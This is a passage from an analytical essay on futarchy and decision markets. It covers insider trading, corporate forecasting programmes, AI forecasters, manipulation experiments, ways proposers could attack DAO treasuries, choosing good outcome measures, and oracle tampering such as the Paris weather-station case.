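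Letting insiders trade makes prices more accurate, but it drives other traders away and can break the law. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) warns that rules against insider trading may discourage companies from trying these markets. For example, a market on whether a product will ship on time could reveal information that affects the company's share price. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Hanson argues that decision markets threaten ordinary investors less, because an insider can buy in one conditional market and sell in the other without revealing much about the company's overall value.

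Governments have the same problem with higher stakes. Federal prosecutors allege that a US Army sergeant made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about the operation against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Hanson mentions a bill in Congress that would ban all government officials from trading in prediction markets. The ban would protect secrets, but in a national futarchy it would exclude many of the people who know how policies work.

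Betting law also reduces the number of possible traders. In late 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, sued the Irish prediction market Intrade for running an unlicensed exchange. According to *Death at the Summit* (2013), Intrade then barred Americans, who made up 75% of its users. It closed a few months later, though an audit had also found $2.6 million in poorly documented transfers to its founder. Kalshi and Polymarket now operate on a much larger scale, but *Prediction markets for the future* (Rich, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether such markets are gambling, which American states regulate, or financial contracts, which only the CFTC regulates.

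A company can avoid most of this by giving its employees the money they bet with. It can also use play money. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, describes a contest over a full American football season between his play-money market, NewsFutures, and the real-money exchange TradeSports. Ranked against 1,947 individual forecasters, NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth. His later play-money market, Hypermind, beat two real-money markets on the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination and election, and the French presidency.

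Servan-Schreiber has earned his living from such markets for 25 years, but the comparisons are good evidence that traders don't need to risk their own money. Those comparisons all concerned public events that thousands of people already followed closely. Traders in Optimism's play-money contest had far less public information, and their forecasts were much too high.

### Markets inside companies and governments

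Companies tried forecasting markets long before DAOs existed. Yagudin and colleagues list more than two dozen large organisations that did, including Microsoft, Intel, Boeing and Siemens. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied three of the biggest programmes.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 chosen employees |
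| Main questions | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | Weekly sales and the appeal of new car features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
| Prizes | $10,000 a quarter, by raffle | A few $100 gift certificates, by raffle | None, but the best traders got publicity |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |

Google, Ford and Koch all got useful forecasts from small markets with tiny prizes. At Ford, the markets' forecasts of weekly sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than the company expert's. That comparison covered only six models over 13 weeks, and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. At Koch, 57 of the 58 people invited took part without any cash prize. Traders at Google and Ford were too optimistic at first, but the errors had disappeared by the end of the study in Google's markets and Ford's sales markets. Experienced traders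 bet against the errors, and less skilful traders traded less.

These markets seldom decided anything. Most of Google's markets were about goals that managers had already set. In one case, traders kept giving poor odds on a goal to hire a senior executive, which the company had missed for six quarters. The odds pointed to a problem but not to a solution. A senior manager then changed the plans for the new team and the type of candidate, and Google made the hire that quarter.

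Ford came closer to a decision market. Employees bet on whether a focus group would like a proposed feature at a given price, and Ford later said it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner based on the trading. Market prices for features with mixed support were too high, so the unpopular features were probably even less appealing than traders thought. These markets were simpler than futarchy because Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never had to cancel a trade.

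Even successful programmes tended to end when their champions left. Hewlett-Packard's apparently stopped when its collaboration with Caltech academics finished. Google's first market, Prophit, closed after its founders left and, according to *Mantic Monday*, nobody really knew what to do with it. Employees started a second one, Gleangen, in 2020.

Government trials have also had trouble reaching decision-makers. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned markets on events in the Middle East, but cancelled them after members of Congress objected to betting on national security. Hanson recalls another complaint, that the government already employed intelligence analysts to answer such questions. He later ran a team in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies that he estimated cost about $10 million a year. According to GiveWell's notes, he doubted it would persuade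 many people, because outsiders couldn't tell what effect it had on the agencies' work. A current exception is Glimt, a Swedish project that sends forecasts from 20,000 volunteers to Ukrainian intelligence, but it is a poll that combines their estimates, with no trading.

Hanson thinks managers often don't want accurate forecasts. In *Heads In The Sand*, he endorses the explanation that a manager with a good forecast has no excuse for ignoring it. *Fail Faster* adds that bosses prefer to suppress early signs that a project is failing. The people in charge may also have private aims. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he gives the example of a university hiring committee whose members officially want the best researcher but would like a colleague who will help them personally. A market that forecast each candidate's performance would expose the difference. In *My Best Idea* (2026), written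 30 years after he first proposed decision markets, Hanson still blames office politics for how few organisations are willing to try them.

There are more ordinary explanations. Yagudin and colleagues found it hard to write questions that were precise enough to settle, useful to managers and interesting to traders. The software was clumsy, and few employees had any practice with probabilities. A market might also improve decisions by 20% without anyone noticing. Yagudin and colleagues were much more confident that companies had abandoned these markets than about why. Managers buy software that forecasts sales or staff turnover, even though those forecasts can also embarrass them, so fear of accountability can't be the only reason.

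DAOs provide a partial test of Hanson's explanation. MetaDAO's founders wanted the markets and made them binding, so nobody had to overcome reluctant managers, yet most proposals still drew few traders. The cost of informed trading therefore seems to be an obstacle even when managers want the truth.

### Fewer decisions, shared money and AI traders

The simplest remedy is to run fewer markets on larger decisions. The reward for correcting a price grows with the square of the error, so one market on a whole year's budget is far more attractive to traders than twelve monthly ones. MetaDAO already does something like this by giving teams a monthly allowance that needs no further approval. But a large package can pass with bad parts in it. Hanson answers that somebody can then propose removing the bad part, but that requires another market on a smaller decision.

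Hanson would also pay for good ideas. In his scheme for a government, people bid for a limited number of daily slots to propose a bill, and if the bill passes, its proposer receives perhaps 5% of the gain the market estimates. At that rate, a DAO worth $10 million would pay $2,500 for an idea that traders expected to add 0.5% to its value, enough to cover several days of work. But the reward depends on the market's estimate, not the eventual result, so proposers would have a reason to push the estimate up.

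Organisations can use the same liquidity more than once. If each market lasts three days, an organisation that makes 200 decisions a year has fewer than two open at a time on average, and it can move money from one to the next. If every market has to wait another 90 days for a result, about 51 are open at once, which requires about $353,000 with *b* at $10,000 and split deposits. Hanson has also designed markets that cover many related questions, so that traders can bet on combinations without a separate pool for each. Reusing liquidity and combining markets both save money, but somebody still has to study every proposal.

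AI forecasters could greatly reduce the liquidity needed to attract informed traders. A pool needs about $80 million on each side to pay someone $500 for finding a 0.5% effect. If a model can do the work for $1, the pool needs only about $160,000 on each side. *Finding the Edges of Prediction Markets* reports that the investment firm a16z expects AI agents to supply attention and liquidity to obscure markets. It also quotes Anatoly Yakovenko, a co-founder of Solana, who thinks cheaper intelligence will make many more markets viable.

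There is some evidence that AI forecasters are good enough. According to Asterisk, FutureSearch entered AI forecasters in a play-money market in January 2024 and outperformed most human traders, using models far weaker than today's. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. But both concern ordinary forecasts, where everyone eventually sees the answer, so they don't show how well AI can estimate the difference in outcomes between adopting a proposal and rejecting it.

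An AI trader with low research costs still needs money to trade with. Like a person, it faces price moves unrelated to the proposal, though it could spread that risk over hundreds of proposals in many organisations. Traders that all run on the same few models may also make the same mistakes, so a market full of them could contain much less independent information than its trading volume suggests.

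An organisation might decide it no longer needs the market. An Asterisk article predicts that most people will prefer asking a chatbot, which can explain its forecast and answer follow-up questions. A company could also get an informed forecast by letting a model read confidential files it would never show to outside traders, but nobody outside could bet against that forecast if it was wrong.

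## Manipulation and the screening of proposals

Informed traders need someone to trade against at a profit, and a manipulator may be ideal. Suppose a token will be worth $1.00 if a proposal passes, and a supporter keeps buying pass tokens at $1.10 to make the proposal look good. A trader who knows the token's value can sell to the supporter and expect to gain 10 cents a token. Larger distortions offer larger gains, so manipulation should attract traders who push the price back.

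*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this defence mathematically. One trader wants the price to be close to a secret target, which the others know only roughly. The others allow for the direction in which they expect the manipulator to push, so it has no effect on prices. Uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate, because it leaves more errors for informed traders to exploit and so gives more people a reason to become informed. The argument depends on people who can get the information and have money to trade on it, and both are scarce in most DAOs' markets.

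### Do false prices last?

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested the defence in a laboratory in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the experiment. Traders exchanged an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half the traders one amount it would not pay and told the rest the other, so the traders' combined information identified the payout. In some sessions, certain traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push prices up. The other traders allowed for this, and the manipulation failed.

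Knowing which way the manipulators would push made this fairly easy. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) reports a later experiment in which the manipulators' target could be high or low. They earned a bonus for misleading observers who were guessing the asset's value from its price. They tried to distort the price, but the researchers found no evidence that the observers' forecasts got worse. In both experiments, several manipulators shared the same goal and each paid for their own bad trades, so each could hope that the others would bear the cost.

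Deck and colleagues removed these restraints and got the opposite result. Eight traders exchanged shares worth either 100 or 0, and each had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. In 16 of the 20 rounds they faced a manipulator who knew the true value and had a third of the market's cash. The manipulator was paid only according to how badly a group of forecasters watching the market misjudged the result.

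In sessions without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate from all eight clues. The correlation was 0.59 in sessions without manipulators where the traders had as much cash as the market with a manipulator, and about zero in the manipulated session. Forecasters with no earlier experience did worse than chance: their forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth.

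The manipulation was also cheap. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, even though they had no reason to care about one. Knowing the result in advance probably helped, and a proposer who knows that the promised work will never happen has a similar advantage. But Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind and deliberately tilted the design in the manipulators' favour. They showed that a rich and determined manipulator can ruin a market, but their experiment provides little evidence of how often this would happen.

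Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, the play-money site. They selected 817 markets with at least ten traders each and randomly divided them into thirds. In one third they bet until the price had risen by five percentage points, in another until it had fallen by five, and they left the rest alone. No bet cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2 in donations to charity.

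Other traders were slow to correct these meaningless bets. The ten-point gap between the first two groups was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Traders corrected prices faster in busier markets, undoing 51% of the gap within a week where there had been some trading in the day before the bet, and 19% where there had been none. They also seemed to correct more when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, which gave them a second estimate to compare with the price, but a DAO's proposal almost never has a second estimate.

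The researchers repeated the test with real money in 110 markets, moving prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. They had prices from every market for the next six days, and at the end of that period the average price was still higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow correction with a model. In it, traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they stop before fully reversing a false price. Some also treat the new price as information and change their own estimates. In a simulated market with 11 traders, only about 40% of the shock disappeared when traders never changed their estimates, and none of it did when they fully believed the price. The economist Colin Camerer's experimental bets at a racetrack, by contrast, stopped affecting the odds within about 20 minutes. Regular bettors probably agree much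 more about a horse's odds than traders do about an unusual proposal.

Rasooly and Rozzi think they understated the danger. They bet once in each market and always moved the price by the same amount, which might have looked suspicious, whereas a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts. On the other hand, traders in a decision market usually know who would receive the money and can watch for suspicious buying. But suspicion can also lead to worse decisions. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers in an experiment made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present, and that the mere suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies. Those managers could ignore a price, but in a binding market a program carries out the result however suspicious the price looks.

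### When the decision pays for the attack

The standard defence assumes that a manipulator will eventually run out of money or patience. In a binding market, however, what the manipulator gains from the decision can cover the trading losses. The experiment by Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, in which manipulation disappeared once a second trader joined, did not test this, because participants had no stake in which urn the decision-maker chose. In an earlier experiment, *Collective Intelligence in Market-Based Social Decision Making* (2013), Gimpel and Teschner did give people a stake. They report that those people manipulated the market and made the decisions worse, although the usual market design still did better than choosing at random.

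The size of the threat depends on a short calculation. Let *B* be what the attacker gains if the proposal passes, *v* what a pass token is really worth, *F* the fail price and *t* the passing threshold. The attacker has to hold the pass price at (1 + *t*) × *F*, and so overpays for each token by

*d* = (1 + *t*) × *F* − *v*.

If other traders sell *n* tokens at that price, the attacker loses *n* × *d*. The attack is profitable as long as

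*B* > *n* × *d*.

The consultant in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* who wants $1 million for useless work pays $1.02 for pass tokens worth $0.98, a distortion of $0.04, so opponents have to sell

$1,000,000 / $0.04 = 25 million tokens

before the attack stops paying. To buy that many, the consultant would need $25.5 million. Most of it would come back on reselling the tokens, but only if somebody wanted to buy 25 million of them at 98 cents. The need for so much capital is probably the best protection most organisations have.

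If the attack fails, the exchange reverses the consultant's purchases, and the consultant loses only the cost of filing the proposal and the use of the money for a few days. The exchange also reverses the opponents' sales, so they earn 4 cents a token if the theft succeeds and nothing if they stop it.

Twenty-five million tokens may be a large part of the supply. If the $1 million payment is the only damage and it costs each token 2 cents, there must be 50 million tokens, and opponents have to sell half of them. More generally, if an attacker takes a share *h* of the tokens' total value and gives nothing in return, the share of all tokens that opponents have to sell is

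*h* / (*h* + *t*).

| Share of value taken | No threshold | 2% threshold | 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 20% | 14% |
| 2% | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 83% | 77% |

A threshold therefore helps most against small thefts. Large ones need more opposing sales, but they also alarm more holders into selling.

### Holders who won't sell

Getting holders to sell half the tokens is hard, because someone who opposes a proposal may still value the token above the price on offer. A holder who values it at $1.20, and expects the consultant's payment to cut that by 2%, would still value it at about $1.18 and so won't sell pass tokens at $1.02. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* treats this as most dangerous when a proposal is only slightly harmful, since few holders will give up their stake over a small loss.

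The proposed defence is short selling, which lets people bet against the pass token without owning it, so sceptics who would never buy the token can still trade. They might use a contract that tracks the pass token's price and settles in dollars, with a deposit to cover possible losses.

A token's price has no upper limit, so neither does a short seller's possible loss. In *No-Corner Futarchy*, Hanson uses contracts with capped payouts. With a cap of $2, someone who sells at $1.02 has to deposit another 98 cents and can't lose more than that. To stop a rich buyer from cornering the market, Hanson would cancel the decision and leave policy unchanged if a conditional price stayed close to the cap. A higher cap would mean fewer cancellations but larger deposits. The rule stops only extreme buying, so it wouldn't stop the consultant, whose price of $1.02 is far below the cap.

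Short sellers also take risks that a holder who sells does not. The proposal may be better than it looks, or the proposer may respond to heavy selling by doing the work after all. To sell 10 million tokens under a $2 cap, short sellers would have to deposit $9.8 million, and they would make no trading profit if they blocked the proposal. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, traders could sell shares they didn't own by setting aside the full payout, but this did not protect the market from manipulation. Short selling would make attacks on a DAO more expensive, but it can't guarantee that enough people will oppose them.

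### Proposals written to defeat the market

The remaining problems described in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* come from what a proposer promises, hides or threatens, and better trading rules do little to solve them.

A proposer can treat **delivery as optional**. In the essay's example, someone asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership with a digital wallet. The work would cost $180,000 and would justify a pass price of $1.02. Without it, a pass token is worth $0.99. The proposer buys pass tokens at $1.02 and waits to see how many people sell. If they sell 4 million, the proposer can take the money, skip the work and lose only

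4 million × $0.03 = $120,000

on the tokens. Above 6 million, doing the work becomes cheaper, and once it is done the tokens are worth what the proposer paid for them. The worst result for the proposer is therefore an honest profit of $120,000. Sceptics who sell heavily may get the work done for everyone else and make nothing themselves.

The proposed defence is to give the proposer an enforceable duty to deliver. A contract does not help if it lets the proposer decide whether to do the work, so somebody has to check the terms before trading starts. Paying only on completion would remove most of the temptation, but somebody would then have to judge whether the work was complete.

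**Uncertainty** offers another opening. Suppose a growth campaign costs $600,000 and has a 20% chance of including a valuable joint promotion with a major exchange. With the promotion the campaign is worth $1.2 million, and without it $100,000. On average the organisation would lose

$600,000 − (0.20 × $1,200,000 + 0.80 × $100,000) = $280,000.

But if traders expect the proposal to pass mainly when the promotion comes through, they will price pass tokens as if it already has. In the example, this adds 2% to the token price, just enough to meet the threshold. This is decision selection bias again, but here the proposer creates it on purpose by filing before the key fact is known. As with the engineer's report, the danger is that the proposal passes before any bad news arrives, or before the average price reflects it.

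The essay's main remedy is to follow the market's recommendation in most cases but cancel the trades. Trades would stand only in the remaining cases, which are chosen at random and in which chance decides whether the proposal passes. This removes the bias, but some treasury raids would pass by luck. The essay also proposes that reviewers reject or penalise proposals that leave out important information.

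**Deliberate vagueness** works by frightening sceptics away. A proposer asks for $750,000 to pay a trading firm and keeps the firm's name and terms confidential. The deal is really worth $150,000. A sceptic could sell a million pass tokens at $1.02 and make $26,000 if the deal is as bad as it looks. If the secret terms turn out to be excellent, a pass token will be worth $1.08 and the sceptic will lose $60,000. With a 40% chance of excellent terms, the expected result is

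0.60 × $26,000 − 0.40 × $60,000 = −$8,400.

The sceptic thinks the deal is probably bad but would need to be about 70% sure before selling made sense.

Someone with a good proposal may also hide the details, buy pass tokens while they are cheap and reveal everything later, so traders can't assume that vague proposals are bad. The suggested defence is to reject unclear proposals before trading and make important promises enforceable. Applying this strictly would cause trouble for honest teams. MetaDAO's traders, for example, let its team negotiate token sales in private, and a reviewer would have to distinguish that secrecy from the kind that hides a bad deal.

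The last tactic is to **threaten the organisation**. A firm that supplies trading liquidity asks for a $500,000 renewal worth only $100,000. Traders value pass tokens at $0.99. The firm then makes it clear that it will withdraw if the proposal fails, and the fail price drops to $0.965. With a 2% threshold, the proposal needs a pass price of only

1.02 × $0.965 = $0.984,

so it passes without the firm buying a single token.

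Traders have priced this example correctly, because once the threat exists, paying is better than refusing. The organisation would do better in the long run if everyone knew it never paid, because nobody would then threaten it, but it can't commit to that if it decides each proposal by comparing two prices. The essay proposes that reviewers reject such proposals or confiscate part of the proposer's deposit, but threats are hard to tell from facts. When MetaDAO's founders asked for a pay plan, traders had to consider that they might leave without one. An unpaid team that says it will leave is giving useful information if it does plan to go, but the same statement from a different team could be blackmail.

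### Would holders punish extraction?

A reader who follows Kleros replied that these attacks may matter less in practice than in theory. If an organisation lets someone take 2% once, people will expect it to happen again, so the token should fall by much more than 2% in the pass market. The reader borrowed this reasoning from David Friedman's work on property rights. Someone who pays a small tribute gives up the only obvious place to stop, and then has no good reason to refuse a slightly larger demand.

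The reader was thinking of a real case in which someone asked the Kleros Cooperative for a developer's job at above the market rate, when it had no vacancies and was cutting costs. The direct cost might have been 1% or 2% of the token's value. But the reader would have traded the token at a discount of 5% to 10% if the proposal passed, because hiring the person would have shown that Kleros hired people for political reasons.

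A discount that large would change the consultant's calculation. If pass tokens were worth $0.90 to $0.95, the distortion would be 7 to 12 cents instead of 4, and 8.3 million to 14.3 million tokens of opposing sales would be enough to make the attack unprofitable.

The essay's author answered that Friedman's argument depends on having no rule left after the first payment. Futarchy applies the same rule to every proposal, so approving one bad payment doesn't make the next one easier to approve. It may show that the organisation was already vulnerable, but it doesn't make the organisation more vulnerable. The reader thought that showing the vulnerability was enough, because traders don't know whether the organisation whose tokens they hold can be robbed, and they learn that it can if a robbery succeeds.

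The author accepted that this effect gives some protection, but pointed out that it is a form of decision selection bias. To stop being open to proposals built around uncertain news, an organisation would have to remove the bias and lose the protection. A successful theft may also lead the organisation to improve its defences, which might make later thefts less likely.

The author objects, more practically, that a lower valuation matters only if it makes people sell. A holder who values the token at $1.20 and takes off 10% still thinks it is worth $1.08, and won't sell at $1.02. The reader's argument works better against threats, where the pass price can fall without the attacker buying to support it. In the liquidity firm's case, a further discount of about 0.6% would block the payment. But if the firm could cut the fail price to 90 cents, even a further 5% discount would leave the pass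 price well above the level the firm needs.

Both sides argued mostly from invented figures and intuition, so neither settles how holders would behave. The attempts on MetaDAO's and Umbra's treasuries failed, which gives the reader's view some support, but those attempts were crude. A slightly overpriced contract with a plausible purpose would be much harder to recognise as an attack, and holders who didn't recognise it would have no reason to apply a special discount.

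### What reviewers would have to judge

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that robust token-price futarchy can't be both fully open and fully automatic, though it allows that there may be a better solution nobody has found yet. This seems right for an organisation that has a large treasury and lets anyone make proposals. Deeper markets and short selling would make it more expensive to maintain a false price. They would not help against a credible threat, because in that case the market price is already correct, and would do little about a proposer who exploits uncertain news. MetaDAO already relies on people to some extent, since its key holders can cancel a proposal.

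Reviewers would only need to check that a proposal's terms were clear and enforceable, leaving traders to estimate what it was worth. This is a narrower job than a board's, and the market could still reject a properly written proposal that cost too much.

Even so, screening partly departs from Hanson's idea of futarchy, in which people vote on values and leave questions of fact to the market. Reviewers would answer some questions of fact before anyone could trade, such as whether a supplier would really leave, whether a contractor can deliver and whether a missing detail matters. Their mistakes would also be hard to detect, because a proposal they wrongly rejected would never have a price.

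An organisation could limit the damage by requiring reviewers to publish their reasons and giving them only a veto, so that any proposal they approved would still have to pass the market. Reviewers could still favour their own proposals or block a proposal to replace them, so somebody outside the market has to be able to remove them. In a DAO, that would normally mean a vote of token holders, with the same low turnout and dominant delegates that made futarchy attractive.

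## What makes a measure fit to govern by

Screening proposals and attracting more traders can make conditional prices harder to distort, but neither helps if the measure of success is badly chosen. Traders earn money by predicting that measure, so even honest, well-informed traders will approve a harmful proposal that raises it.

### Five tests

A measure should **track what members value**. In *Merkle's Futarchy*, Hanson prefers measures tied to an organisation's purpose, such as attendance for a conference, or how many people a charity helps and by how much.

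It should also **respond to the decision before the market settles**. Hanson accepts that most government decisions are too small to have a detectable effect on national welfare, so he proposes narrower measures for smaller decisions. A government would use a market on national welfare to approve a general policy on stadiums, then use later markets to assess each stadium by its profits or its effect on the region. An organisation could likewise choose a separate measure for a single fee or rate. But a stadium can make a profit by taking customers from a nearby theatre, so somebody has to check that improving the narrow measure also improves the broad one.

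**Other events should have little effect on the measure.** A recession adds to traders' risk and makes a policy's small effects hard to see. It doesn't necessarily bias the comparison, since it would come whether or not the policy passed.

A good result should be **hard to fake**. Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, proposed a futarchy in which all citizens would rate their past year from 0 to 1. Hanson objected that people would almost always do best by answering either 0 or 1, since they could exaggerate without penalty.

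Finally, an oracle should be able to **report the measure without dispute**. The measure must be defined precisely before trading starts, and traders must understand the definition. At Optimism, traders did not understand it in Rocket Pool's case.

### Four measures compared

Hanson's simplest definition of national welfare is a long-run average of the square root of GDP, with later years counting slightly less. The square root makes extra income count for less as a country gets richer, so doubling GDP raises the measure by only 41%. Legislators could then add lifespan, leisure or environmental quality.

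The table compares this with three measures that a DAO running a lending service might use. The scores are rough judgements.

| Test | National welfare | Token price | TVL | Revenue net of incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks what members value | Good: legislators can add what GDP leaves out | Fair: suits investors, but users may not benefit | Poor: ignores what the deposits cost to attract | Fair: shows whether users bring in more than they cost, but not how much they benefit |
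| Responds in time | Poor: most policies have small, slow effects | Good: traders price in later effects at once | Good: deposits can follow reward rates within days | Fair: new users may take months to repay their cost |
| Little moved by other events | Poor: wars and recessions affect it | Poor: follows the crypto market | Poor: falls when the deposited assets lose value | Poor: fees depend on how busy crypto markets are |
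| Costly to fake | Good: several agencies can check each other | Fair: expensive for a large token, cheap for a small one | Poor: depositors will lend their money briefly for a small reward | Good: fake customers have to pay real fees |
| Reported without dispute | Fair: agencies revise GDP, and some additions need judgement | Good: exchanges publish it constantly | Fair: often readable from the blockchain, but definitions differ | Fair: fees are public, but people may disagree about what counts as an incentive |

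All four measures are vulnerable to outside events. An organisation can reduce the effect on TVL by measuring it in ether or as a share of all deposits on its network.

The four measures differ most in how much they cost to fake. If depositors will move their money for an extra 10% a year, adding $1 million of TVL costs about $274 a day. Adding $1 million to revenue with fake transactions costs about $1 million in fees, unless the faker gets some of the fees back.

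### Goodhart's law

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that reclassify patients to improve their reported results. Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was supposed to produce nails by the ton and made a few enormous ones.

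Suppose a lending protocol judges proposals by its TVL on a single day, 90 days after the decision. Traders expect $118 million if nothing changes, and the passing threshold is $5 million. Someone proposes spending $200,000 on rewards for new deposits during the last two weeks before the settlement date. If depositors want an extra 10% a year, the rewards will attract

$200,000 / (0.10 × 14/365) ≈ $52 million.

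Traders can work this out too, so they forecast TVL of $170 million if the proposal passes and $118 million if it fails, a gap ten times the threshold. The protocol pays the rewards, TVL reaches $170 million on the settlement date, and the depositors then take their money elsewhere. TVL falls back to what it would have been anyway, and the treasury has $200,000 less.

Every trader forecast correctly, and nobody lied or manipulated a price. Someone who saw that the plan was wasteful would have lost money betting against it, and more liquidity would only have made the bad decision more certain.

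There is good evidence that deposits behave roughly like this, though some would probably stay. *Phantom Liquidity in Decentralized Lending* (Park and Stinner, 2024) found that rewards on Aave and Compound, the largest blockchain lending protocols, attracted both depositors and borrowers, and that ending the rewards led to withdrawals.

Hanson recognises that futarchy would favour policies that raise the measure without raising real welfare. He replies that businesses have similar problems when they pay managers and salespeople by results, and often keep these problems under control. He also contrasts traders with a teacher who earns a bonus for high test scores and neglects everything the test leaves out. He argues that traders only forecast the result and don't work to produce it, so a measure can safely include important things that are hard to measure precisely.

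This answer is reasonable for traders but leaves out the people who write proposals, who can shape a policy around the measure just as the teacher shapes lessons around the test. Hanson also thought it unlikely that anyone could bias a decision by corrupting a measurement. He reasoned that they would have to commit to corrupting it only if the decision went one way, and either convince traders of that commitment or have a lot of money to bet. A reward campaign meets these conditions easily and legally, because the extra deposits arrive only if the proposal passes and everyone can read the terms.

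### What averages, longer horizons and net revenue repair

The table compares this campaign with a better one that also costs $200,000. The better campaign pays its rewards at the start and immediately attracts $40 million that stays for years. The protocol earns 0.5% a year on deposits.

| Measure | $52 million for the last two weeks | $40 million that stays |
|---|---|---|
| TVL on day 90 | +$52 million | +$40 million |
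| Average TVL over 90 days | +$8 million | +$40 million |
| TVL on day 270 | No change | +$40 million |
| Revenue minus rewards over 90 days | −$190,000 | −$151,000 |
| Revenue minus rewards over two years | −$190,000 | +$200,000 |

Averaging ranks the two campaigns correctly, but the wasteful one still adds $8 million to the average, so it passes the $5 million threshold. Its proposer could also restore the full $52 million effect by asking for about $1.3 million and paying depositors for all 90 days. Averaging makes faking more expensive, but that doesn't deter a proposer who is spending the treasury's money.

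Waiting until day 270 works much better, because the temporary deposits have gone by then. But traders must leave their money in the market three times as long, and more unrelated events can affect the result. If such events typically move TVL by 10% a month, independently each month, they move it by about 17% over three months and 30% over nine, while an effect of $5 million is about 4% of this protocol's TVL. The team could also start another reward campaign just before day 270.

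Members may change their minds about the measure during a long wait. Hanson would have somebody keep calculating every old definition until all bets on it have settled. For national welfare, he suggests averaging the next twenty years and adding a weighted figure for welfare as the government will define it at the end of that period. His veto market could also block the wasteful campaign if traders expected members to replace plain TVL with a better measure within a year.

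Subtracting the cost of rewards makes the wasteful campaign easy to identify at once, but over 90 days the good campaign also fails the test because it needs a year to pay for itself. Net revenue therefore needs a longer horizon than TVL, which brings the same extra cost and risk for traders.

Some costs don't appear in a protocol's accounts. If a network's foundation pays the rewards, as the Uniswap Foundation did for some of Morpho's on Unichain, the protocol's net revenue overstates how well the campaign performed. A team can also double its fees and report excellent revenue for a quarter while its users look for a cheaper service.

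### How an oracle settles a market

On the settlement date, the oracle submits the measure's value and a program uses it to calculate payouts. In a common design, the person reporting the value puts up a deposit. Anyone who thinks the value is wrong has a fixed time to challenge it with a deposit of their own. If nobody does, the value becomes final. Otherwise, payouts wait while arbitrators or token holders decide who is right, and the loser forfeits some or all of their deposit.

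The deposit has to be large compared with the bets. If each cent of an UP token's payout represents $1 million of TVL, a person with a million UP tokens would gain $50,000 from a report that overstated TVL by $5 million. A $5,000 deposit would deter them only if they expected somebody to check the report.

Weidener and Shilina, in *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025), recommend naming the oracle and its data sources before trading starts and keeping the oracle independent of the proposer. If anyone changes the definition or the dates, the market should restart. Hanson suggests having several agencies measure the same thing and using the median. If two honest oracles report $129 million and $130 million and a dishonest one reports $170 million, the median is $130 million, while the average is $143 million.

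People with money at stake may also pressure whoever supplies the facts. In March 2026, Polymarket users threatened Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, because his report of a missile landing near Jerusalem could settle a market with more than $14 million in bets. According to Techdirt, one of them gave him half an hour to change the report.

### The temperature in Paris

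A dispute process is good at catching an oracle that misreports a figure, but less useful when the oracle correctly reports a faked reading.

Polymarket used a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the station recorded sudden jumps of 4°C and 5°C, enough to set each day's high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on the second evening, the temperature had fallen from a peak of 18.8°C to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity also dropped sharply. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual.

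NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a $21,398 profit on a $119 bet. That return implies a market probability of about 0.6% for the result. No other station in the area recorded the jump. According to DL News, France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint based on sensor data and physical findings on one of its instruments. Online suggestions that someone used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer remain speculation, and the press reports from April do not establish who was responsible.

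A daily maximum is unusually easy to fake because one brief spike is enough. A 5°C jump lasting half an hour at one station would raise that station's 24-hour average by only about 0.1°C and would have little or no effect on the median of several stations. Rather than use several stations, Polymarket switched on 19 April to one at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget, so its Paris bets still depended on a single site.

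In a decision market, tampering like this would come too late to change the decision. It could still bias the prices beforehand if traders thought it more likely under one option than the other. Even if they thought it equally likely under both, honest traders would have less reason to research a result that somebody might fake.

### Decentralised science

DAOs that fund scientific research should have an advantage in choosing measures, because their projects often have definite milestones. Weidener and Shilina examined votes at 13 of these DAOs from January 2024 to April 2025. ValleyDAO, AthenaDAO and BiohackerDAO approved all 27 of their combined proposals. One AthenaDAO vote had six voters, about 1.3% of token holders. Voters disagreed much more at VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing. They rejected seven of its 26 proposals, and 19 drew votes against.

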